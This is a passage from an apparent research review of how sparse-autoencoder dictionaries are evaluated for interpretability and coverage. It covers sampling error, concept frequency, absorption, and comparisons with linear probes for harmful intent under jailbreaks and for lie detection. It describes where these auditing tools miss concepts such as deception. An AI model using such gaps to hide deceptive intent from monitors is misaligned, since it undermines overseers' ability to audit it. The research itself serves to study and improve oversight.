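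Suppose a researcher draws 100 latents at random and finds 80 interpretable. A standard 95% interval for the true share, due to Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. The size of the dictionary hardly affects it, so 100 latents are as informative about a dictionary of 12 million as about one of 12,000. A claim that most latents on a list are interpretable is therefore cheap to support.

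Small samples are less useful for finer comparisons. In Paulo and Belrose, a third of the 56 latents scored over 80%. If we treat those latents as a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 47%. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train dictionaries, compares methods using 128 latents from each dictionary. If the true share is 80%, the margin of error for a sample of that size is about seven points either way, so we would miss a modest difference between two methods.

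Safety questions are often about rare latents, and for these a small sample is nearly useless. Suppose a researcher examines 300 random latents and finds none of some dangerous kind. If the true share is p, the chance of drawing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 latents, the bound is 1%. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million alive latents, so after finding 300 harmless latents in a row, the researcher still could not rule out 120,000 dangerous ones.

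Even that bound assumes the researcher recognises every dangerous latent in the sample. If the descriptions are so vague that the researcher misses half of them, the bound doubles to 240,000.

If exactly 50 of the dictionary's 12 million latents are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.04% chance of including at least one (100 × 50 ÷ 12,000,000). For a 95% chance, the researcher would need to sample about 700,000 latents.

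At that point it may be simpler to describe every latent. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their method could describe a million latents for $200, which comes to $2,400 for 12 million. Checking all 12 million descriptions would cost more, about $70,000 at their price for detection scoring with an open model, but that is still within a large laboratory's budget.

A full count would remove the sampling error but not the labelling errors. If an automated search for dangerous descriptions wrongly flagged one harmless latent in 1,000, it would produce about 12,000 false alarms alongside the 50 real cases. People could sort through that many latents, so the search would have an advantage over sampling. But it would still cover only the concepts for which the dictionary has latents.

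### Concepts that are not on the list

A concept without a latent can't appear in a sample of latents. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts, and its dictionary has 100 latents, each a perfect match for a different concept. Every latent in every sample will be interpretable, so the dictionary scores 100% on interpretability, but it covers only 10% of the concepts. Even examining all 100 latents won't reveal the other 900 concepts.

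The two measures can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. A second dictionary for the same model might have 2,000 latents, of which 1,000 match the 1,000 concepts and the rest are noise. It would score 50% on interpretability and 100% on coverage. An auditor would much prefer it to the first dictionary, although a random-sample study would rate it far lower.

Near-duplicate latents widen the gap. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. All of these latents may be interpretable, and the finer distinctions between them may be real, but a random draw gives a topic with a hundred latents a hundred times the weight of a topic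 with one.

Researchers also exclude some latents before they sample. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of their 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired on 100 million examples and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. This was reasonable, because almost none of the very rare latents they looked at were interpretable and the group seemed to be a by-product of training. But their ratings describe only the remaining 89% of the dictionary.

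Which latents look dead depends on the text and the length of the passages. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the latents in each layer never fired. The figure fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with short passages from a collection closer to the dictionary's training data. A latent for a rare danger could easily be excluded as dead because the chosen text never mentions that danger.

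In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported how interpretable the typical latent was, then separately asked what fraction of the model's true features they had found, if a set of true features exists. They included this second question in the topic they were "least able to answer".

### Interpretable latents from untrained models

The sampling frame limits what we can infer about missing concepts. The latents that are present also pose a problem, because a latent can be easy to interpret even if the model has learned nothing.

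In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and several untrained versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A third was the model before its first training step.

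They also ran a control in which interpretation ought to fail. They fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared. They then drew 100 random latents from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them, mainly by fuzzing.

The trained and untrained versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, however, the untrained versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

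Each time the word "file" appears, an untrained model looks up the same vector for it. The random layers above scramble that vector in much the same way each time, so activations on "file" tend to resemble one another. A sparse autoencoder can find the direction they share and give it a latent. The describing model then writes "the word 'file'", and the judge predicts the latent's firings almost perfectly. The control prevents this by giving "file" no fixed vector.

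Heap and colleagues found evidence for this account by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. They used entropy, −Σ q log q, where q is each token's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of zero. Latents from the untrained models tended to have low entropy at every depth, while in the trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract features.

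The finding weakens the inference from "this latent is interpretable" to "the model learned this". Suppose that 80% of latents are interpretable in a trained model's dictionary and 75% in an untrained one's. A latent is then only 1.07 times as likely to be interpretable in the trained model's dictionary, so interpretability is almost no evidence of learning. The 80% figure would still describe the dictionary correctly. But an auditor who found a latent labelled "poison" could not tell from its interpretability score whether the model had learned anything about poison or merely received the same vector whenever the word appeared.

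Heap and colleagues wrote that dictionaries of trained models may well capture more than those of random models, but that average scores fail to show it. Lamsiyah and colleagues also read the result as a limit on the scores in the settings tested. The practical remedy is to report an untrained model's score beside the trained model's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for this kind of explicit alternative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a related test to dictionaries with random components.

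Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the two cases apart, the simplest of which is to read the latents. Bricken and colleagues had already trained a dictionary on a copy of their one-layer model with its weights shuffled. It contained many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. This suggests that the complex latents they found in the trained model came from training, though random weights are unlikely to produce anything complex in a single layer.

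Entropy could help automate this work, but it isn't enough by itself. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fired on many unrelated tokens. A latent looks like an abstract concept only if it fires on many different tokens and has a description that predicts when it fires.

A better test is to examine a latent's effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues argued that a dictionary is trained only on a layer's activations, not on how the rest of the model uses them, so if a latent's effects on the output also make sense, that must come from the model. They gave Claude descriptions based on where latents fired and asked it to pick out the tokens each latent made more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is direct evidence about what the model learned, and researchers can collect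 it as easily for a random sample as for hand-picked latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether the same latents reappear when a dictionary is retrained. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. A latent counted as reappearing if another dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group shrank drastically, although latents from this model could still get high detection scores.

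Stability therefore distinguished trained from untrained models, although the interpretation scores did not. A random sample from one dictionary will also include some latents that almost no other run would produce. These unstable latents tracked surface details more often than stable ones did. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

An unstable latent may reflect real structure rather than noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries occupied much the same region of the activation space, as if each run had divided the same structure differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a shared plane. The dictionaries recovered the plane each time, but the individual features they learned within it seldom matched.

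Recurrence also does not show that a latent's label is right, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. It is weak evidence of coverage too, because all 96 dictionaries were trained on the same activations in the same order. A concept too rare in the underlying text for one dictionary to learn would probably be missing from the other 95.

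## Tests that start from a list of concepts

To estimate coverage, researchers have to sample concepts instead of latents. They list concepts, then look for a latent that matches each one. The share of listed concepts with a match is a better estimate for other concepts the more closely those concepts resemble the listed ones.

### The completeness test

Templeton and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token. They took the five that fired most strongly and had Sonnet describe what each one fires on. A person then read the five descriptions and counted the concept as covered if at least one gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

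In their example, a description that mentions "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" fails because Feynman is only an illustration. If "such as" is changed to "especially", the description just barely passes.

The clearest result came from the boroughs of London. In the dictionary with 34 million latents, the researchers found matching latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 had no match. Gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain the missing latents, because Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them.

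The 60% has no sampling error, because the researchers tested the whole list. But London boroughs are not a random sample of everything the model represents, so the figure does not estimate the dictionary's overall coverage.

### How common a concept has to be

To find out which concepts get latents, Templeton and colleagues tested four longer lists of 100 to 200 items each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose items that a single word could name with little ambiguity and that varied widely in how often they appear in text. They estimated each item's frequency by searching a collection similar to the dictionaries' training text for the word with a space on either side. This count is rough because it misses any occurrence followed by a comma and, for the element lead, includes uses of the verb "lead".

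Elements that came up often almost always had a latent, while those that came up rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer items in all four categories, and the cut-off fell at about the same frequency across categories.

That cut-off depends on N, the number of alive latents in the dictionary. A concept becomes more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N. When the results are plotted against f × N on a logarithmic scale, where f is the concept's frequency, those for all three dictionaries fall on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

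| Dictionary | Share alive | Alive latents | Even odds of a latent at slightly less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98% | 1.0 million | 1 mention in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 65% | 2.7 million | 1 mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 35% | 12 million | 1 mention in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but most of its latents are dead, so it covers concepts only about 11 times rarer.

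Suppose a concept appears once in 100 million tokens. For the largest dictionary,

f × N = (1 ÷ 100,000,000) × 12,000,000 = 0.12

Even odds require a value slightly below 1, so the concept is about eight times too rare and probably has no latent of its own. To reach even odds, the dictionary would need nearly 100 million alive latents, or about 280 million in total if 65% were again dead.

Training such a dictionary would take a very large amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a dictionary needs some fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so going from 12 million alive latents to 100 million would multiply it by about 70.

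They speculate that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as common as the most common one. If a dictionary with N latents learned the N most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest would be proportional to 1/N, as in the rule.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, a 2026 paper, explains why ordinary training is slow to learn rare concepts. In its analysis, the average training signal for an isolated concept's direction is proportional to how often the concept is present. A concept present on one token in 100 million therefore gets a signal 100 times weaker than one present on one token in a million. The paper proposes a training method that cancels this frequency factor.

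Templeton and colleagues report checking the model's knowledge for only one of the four lists, the boroughs, so a missing latent for an obscure animal might mean that Claude 3 Sonnet barely represents the animal. They also trained the dictionaries on text much like the model's own training data. Words that were rare in one were therefore rare in the other, and they could not tell which rarity mattered.

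### What counts as a match

A borough can pass the test without having a clean latent, because the test measures neither specificity nor sensitivity. The matching rule is lenient in some ways, since each concept gets five chances and a latent for only part of a concept is enough. A latent that fired only on Feynman's lectures would count for Feynman, although it would miss most mentions of him. The person also judges the latent's description rather than its firings, so a latent could pass even if most of its weaker firings were on something else.

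The rule is strict in other ways. A suitable latent does not count if it ranks sixth, or if it fires on an earlier token but not the last one. A good latent can also fail because Sonnet described it too vaguely, which may happen more often for obscure concepts. We don't know whether the lenient or the strict parts of the rule had more effect, so the share of boroughs with clean latents could be above or below 60%.

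### From chemical elements to deception

An auditor might want to use the frequency rule to decide whether a dictionary should have a latent for "intends to mislead the user". The rule depends on how often the concept occurs, which a word search can't measure. Searching for "mislead" would miss a con artist's sales pitch that doesn't contain the word, and would count a guide to consumer law that uses it often but isn't intended to mislead.

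A language model could label passages and estimate the frequency that way, but the answer would depend on how narrowly the auditor defined the concept. Suppose that deception occurs once in every 10,000 tokens of text, and that one in every 20,000 of those cases is an AI assistant misleading its user about its own work. With 12 million alive latents, deception in general is more than a thousand times as common as it needs to be to get a latent. The narrow concept appears once in 200 million tokens, so it is about 17 times too rare. The dictionary would probably have a latent that fires on the deception in *Othello* but none specific to AI assistants misleading users about their work.

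Nobody knows whether the rule holds for concepts such as intentions, because the four lists contained only concrete things with short names, such as vegetables.

The rule also weakens claims that a model lacks a concept, even when the rule fits that concept. A failed search is informative only when coverage is high, and coverage is high only for common concepts. A model trained on similar text almost certainly represents those, so if a search for one fails, the more likely explanation is a problem with the dictionary or the search. The auditor might be in doubt about a rare concept, but we should expect a search for it to fail whether or not the model represents it.

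### Concepts expressed by several latents together

The completeness test counts a concept as missing if it has no latent of its own. But several latents may still express it together, as in the New York City example from Templeton and colleagues.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* works out when this is possible. The paper treats a concept as the set of activations that are examples of it. On this view, a group of latents picks out the activations on which all of them fire. In the standard design, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can pick out a concept exactly only if one flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all other activations.

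Suppose a concept's activation is at (0, 0) and four other concepts are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the centre from the other four points, so no single latent can pick it out. Two latents can do so together if one fires when the coordinates sum to less than 0.5 and the other fires when they sum to more than −0.5. Each fires on three of the five points, but both fire only at the centre.

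Adding more latents does not always help. If a concept consists of the four outer points, any group of latents that each fire on all four will also fire on the centre.

The number of possible combinations is enormous. If each concept needs its own group of at most *k* latents, a dictionary of N latents can represent at most

C(N, 1) + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, *k*)

concepts, where C(N, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* latents from N. With 12 million latents, there are about 72 trillion pairs. This is only an upper limit, since many pairs will never fire together or will pick out the same inputs as other pairs.

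Latents can express a borough jointly, so the share of boroughs with their own latents may understate how much information about the boroughs the dictionary retains. But this is little help to an auditor, who would have to know which of the 72 trillion pairs to watch. Even when both latents in a pair work perfectly, they can fire together without the combined concept being present. A passage about Chicago and Albany would activate the latents for both "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Latents for "AI assistant" and "lying" would both fire when an assistant truthfully explains how a fraud works.

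### Later tests with labelled lists

Since 2024, researchers have replaced the human judgement of descriptions with labelled examples, which let them measure a match directly. Much of this work uses images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs that people had already labelled with 312 attributes of birds, such as the pattern on the belly, and a second collection with labels for everyday objects. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models. For each attribute they looked for the latent with the best F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

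F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity ÷ (specificity + sensitivity)

A latent with 80% specificity and 60% sensitivity, for example, scores 0.69.

Klotz and colleagues also allowed groups of up to three latents, counting the attribute as detected if any latent in the group fired. Groups matched the labels better than single latents in all four dictionary designs. This suggests that testing only one latent per concept makes dictionaries look worse than they are, although even the groups did much worse than linear probes.

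They found that dictionaries with random weights also scored better as they grew, because a larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match. They therefore subtracted the random dictionary's score. After this correction, two of the four designs did best on the bird attributes with only 512 and 256 latents. Templeton and colleagues had no such baseline when they found that larger dictionaries covered more concepts, though lucky matches would not easily explain why coverage followed the concepts' frequency so closely.

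A good match can still be accidental, so Klotz and colleagues edited images to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents responded. In one design, latents from larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better but responded much less reliably to the edits. They apparently tracked things that tend to accompany an attribute rather than the attribute itself.

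In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on text. They took 145 linguistic features from textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, including some that a word search could not count, such as politeness and metaphor. For each feature, they wrote 50 sentences that had it and 50 minimally edited versions that did not, changing "Would you please sit down", for example, to "Please sit down". They then searched the dictionaries of all 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for latents that switched on when the edit added the feature and off when it removed it. GPT-4o inspected the ten best candidates.

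The chosen latents scored well on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how reliably they switched on and off, with averages ranging from 0.64 for Chinese morphology to 0.86 for Chinese syntax. But Jing and colleagues calculated these averages on the same sentence pairs they had used to choose the latents, which inflates the scores. They also do not report how many of the 145 features had no suitable latent, so their results support many existence claims but no coverage claim.

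Still, the method could be used to search for latents related to deception, even without a word count for that concept. An auditor could write replies in which an assistant admits that its code failed a test, then edit each reply to hide the failure. A search over these pairs could find latents that respond to misleading text, but it would not show that those latents fire when the model itself is trying to mislead someone.

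*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, another 2026 paper, does give a coverage count, though for AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite data into vectors. The paper counts a class as covered if at least one latent separates it from the rest with a score of 0.60 or more, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its dictionaries covered between 111 and 146 of the 159 classes, or 70% to 92%. The raw vectors covered 151, more than any of the dictionaries.

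This shows that a coverage figure means little without a baseline calculated in the same way, and that a low threshold can make coverage look high even when the matches are poor. It does not make the raw vectors easier to interpret, because the threshold is low and one number in a raw vector can count towards many classes at once.

### Calling the shot

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024), Robert Aizi argued that dictionaries had not yet passed the test of finding a latent for a concept named in advance. Aizi wanted to know the probability that a dictionary finds a feature, given that the feature is important.

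Aizi wrote that even if a single feature in Claude held the key to alignment, a dictionary might find it or miss it depending on the random starting point of training, and the method might be predisposed to miss it. The frequency rule gives a reason for the second worry, because training favours common concepts whether or not they are important.

Aizi thought there was already ample evidence that dictionaries fail this test. The post's tally of safety latents is weak evidence, since it compares two hand-picked lists. The London boroughs example is much better evidence, because anyone could have named the boroughs in advance.

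A commenter replied that dictionaries learn whatever is in their training text. The commenter's team had trained one only on chess data, and all its latents were about chess. People who care about particular concepts should therefore train the dictionary on many texts that exhibit them.

Three months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that they had tried this. They looked for latents specific to biological weapons and found few, even in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The most relevant ones responded to materials for making things like bombs and recreational drugs. Templeton and colleagues had already published a bioweapons latent from this dictionary, so the existence claim was true even though the dictionary covered the topic poorly.

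The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts fired on passages about modifying pathogens, for example to help a virus evade defences. Another important latent concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

This result helps resolve the ambiguity in the frequency rule. Only the dictionary's training text changed, not the model, so a concept's frequency in that text matters in its own right. If the rule holds for added text, adding mentions of a missing concept could fill a known gap with little extra compute. A concept with ten mentions per billion tokens would need about 75 more per billion to have an even chance of having a feature in the 12-million-feature dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary enough to achieve the same would multiply the training compute by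 about 70.

The experiment only partly answers Aizi. The researchers named a topic in advance, but they chose the latents afterwards, by finding which ones best predicted harmful prompts. They published no count of the concepts covered before and after. Anthropic also asked readers to treat such notes like preliminary results from a lab meeting. For a stricter test, researchers could fix a list of concepts, add text for a randomly chosen half of them, and see whether that half gained more latents.

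Adding text also works only for dangers that someone has already thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that covering everything in a layer might take more computing power than is currently available for training language models.

Some researchers would say that checking a dictionary for concepts named in advance is the wrong test. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Other methods start from the name of a known concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), for instance, describes placing the words for a concept in a prompt and deriving a direction from the activations that follow, so researchers can add new concepts as needed.

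This is a reasonable defence of using dictionaries for exploration, but it does not support absence claims, which depend on the dictionary having a latent for the specific concept the auditor has in mind. An auditor who has enough examples of a concept to add to a dictionary's training text could instead train a linear probe on them.

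## Concepts that probes find and dictionaries miss

A linear probe trained on such examples can also check a dictionary for gaps. If the probe detects a concept in a layer's activations and no latent in that layer's dictionary does nearly as well, the model contains information that an auditor searching only the dictionary would miss.

### How the comparison works

To train a probe, a researcher collects some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, runs the model on all of them and saves the activation x from one layer. Logistic regression then finds the vector w and constant b for which

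P(concept present) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

best fits the labels. Like a latent's encoder, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, but the researcher fits its weights to the concept.

Researchers usually use the labels when testing the dictionary too. They rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keep the top *k*, and fit a logistic regression to their activations. This tests whether any single latent tracks the concept when *k* = 1, or whether a small group does when *k* is larger.

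The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Only scores on new examples mean much, because a linear classifier with enough inputs can fit even random labels. Activations in Google's Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 numbers, which is enough to fit almost any labelling of 3,585 examples.

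The earlier three-latent dictionary shows how a probe can detect something that no combination of latents can. On the unusual token at (5, −1), the "code" latent has activation 5.75 and the other two have activation 0. An ordinary code token at (5.75, 0) gives the same three activations, so no classifier that uses only the latents can tell the two tokens apart. A probe with w = (0, −1) and b = 0 separates them, because w · x is 1 for the unusual token and 0 for the ordinary one.

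In other cases the dictionary keeps the information but spreads it over many latents. Researchers can tell which has happened by training another probe on the reconstructed activations. If that probe detects the concept well and single latents detect it poorly, the reconstruction preserved the concept, but no single latent represents it cleanly.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison for harmful intent, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to identify user prompts that ask for something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

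The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also made decoys by placing a dangerous request inside an innocent task, such as counting the request's words.

Training used 4,046 prompts with four jailbreaks and two kinds of decoy. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of decoy, such as repeating the text in capitals. The researchers expected latents to do well on this test, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

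| Classifier | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | About 0.999 | About 0.95 |
| Small group of latents | Near perfect with roughly 5 to 20 latents | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Best single latent | Much worse than the linear probe | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases after extra training of the dictionary |

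On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the original activations misranks about one pair in 1,000, while the probe on the rebuilt activations misranks about one in 20. The dictionary therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent but kept most of it, although no single latent carried that information reliably.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or left some out. It may also have represented accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that a small group of latents was no more likely to capture the real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once.

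An absence claim fails under all of these explanations. An auditor who searched the dictionary would find no clean latent for harmful intent, even though a probe could detect it almost perfectly from the model's activations.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionary, because one of its latents had helped the researchers clean the data used to train the linear probe. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the researchers noticed because one of the best latents responded to question marks. They then removed this and other formatting differences, so the probe could no longer learn them.

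### A hundred other concepts

Harmful intent might not be a representative example. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a headline ran on the front page.

The experiment simulated a researcher who tries five standard probing methods on the raw activations and keeps whichever does best on validation data. It then measured whether adding latent-based probes to the options improved the researcher's test scores. With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding the latents also gave no average advantage with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of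 the labels flipped.

Anthropic researchers had reported that latents were slightly better than probes at detecting harmful biology prompts when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their tasks. The share of tasks on which latents won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also use the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

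These results are weaker evidence of missing latents than the harmful-intent study. The main latent-based probes used 16 or 128 latents, and small differences decided many of the comparisons. A dictionary could have a reasonably good latent for each of the 113 concepts and still lose most of the comparisons.

The latent described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

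*Position* summarises another large evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, that tested 500 concepts on synthetic texts with and without each one. Four methods detected the concepts better than the dictionary did, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

Images give a similar result. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. A linear classifier on an image model's vectors reached an F1 score of 0.998. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 in dictionaries that cap how many latents can fire, and 0.752 in dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty.

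This gap is large, but the classifier benefited more from the labels than the combinations of latents did. It could weight each number in the vector separately, whereas a combination of latents counted as firing when all its members fired. The researchers also scored the classifier on the same images they used to train it.

### Lies of different kinds

Lie-detection probes can do about equally well on latents and raw activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The probes used either activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B or the latents of a dictionary for that layer.

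They also estimated how well a probe could do with more suitable training. To do this, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in "No" as the answer, and trained a probe on the resulting activations for half of each test set. The table gives AUROC scores.

| Kind of lie | Usual probe, activations | Usual probe, latents | Probe trained on the same kind of lie, activations | Probe trained on the same kind of lie, latents |
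|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading a user about the model's identity or similar facts | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The dictionary lost little of the information these probes could use. But Moustafa and colleagues do not describe limiting the probes to a few latents, so we cannot tell from this result whether the dictionary has a clean latent for lying. By contrast, Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than latents did.

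The table also shows that probes can fail. The usual probe scored 0.35 on denials of hazardous knowledge, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on that kind of lie scored 0.79, although it may have learned differences specific to that test set. An auditor who relied on the usual probe to conclude that the model was honest would have made the same mistake as one who relied on a latent that failed to fire.

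### Absorption

Absorption is the best-studied reason for a latent to miss cases of its own concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and first produced it in a toy setting with four features. When the features occurred independently, a dictionary with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, just as a token can be the word "short" only if it starts with S. In the new dictionary, the latent for feature 0 did not fire when feature 1 was present.

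We can count what this latent misses. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations and feature 1 in 5%, so in 1,000 activations:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Feature 0 present | 250 |
| Feature 1 also present, so the latent stays silent | 50 |
| Latent fires | 200 |

The latent's sensitivity is 200 out of 250, or 80%. Its specificity is 100%, so someone who read all 200 firings would find nothing wrong.

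Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a concept with clear-cut labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts ending in lines such as "dog has the first letter:" and took the activation at "dog". They trained a probe for each letter and found the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. The latents' average performance varied widely between dictionaries, but no dictionary matched the probes.

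In one dictionary, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's as the S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent normally does, so it added about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction.

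The researchers then tested whether the model was using this information. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the concept "starts with S" while the latent for that concept was zero, which shows that an inactive latent doesn't imply an unused concept.

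Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is with an absorption rate:

absorption rate = (tokens with absorption) ÷ (tokens the probe classifies correctly)

They counted a token as a case of absorption only if none of the main latents for its letter activated and one other latent, slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. This leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed concept, so the true rate is probably higher. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some for Qwen and Llama models, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

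*A Geometric View* repeats the first-letter task with 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and counts the misses. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for three dictionaries that each have about 65,000 latents but differ in how many can fire at once.

| Latents firing per token | Share of a letter's tokens on which only a more specific latent fires | Specificity of the main letter latent |
|---|---|---|
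| 40 | 35% | 80% |
| 160 | 4% | 42% |
| 640 | 0% | 16% |

In the sparsest dictionary, the main latent for a letter fails to fire on about 350 of every 1,000 tokens that start with that letter, because more specific latents fire instead (absorption). When 160 latents can fire per token, absorption falls to about 40 in 1,000, but more than half of the main latent's firings are on tokens that don't start with the letter. At 640, no tokens are absorbed, but the main latent fires on so many other tokens that it is almost useless as a detector.

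Watching a few extra latents can recover many of the missed tokens, but not always. In one smaller dictionary, the S latent missed 682 tokens, and one latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them (45%). In other cases, the missed tokens were scattered among latents for individual words and stems, each accounting for about 1% of them. An auditor would need dozens of these latents to recover half of the missed tokens.

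Some misses are not caused by absorption. The latents for the letter B often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and linear probes also did badly on these verbs. The paper attributes such misses to the model, which encodes the first letter of these words only weakly. Comparing a latent with a probe can therefore help an auditor decide whether a miss comes from the dictionary or the model.

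### Training data that lacks the concept

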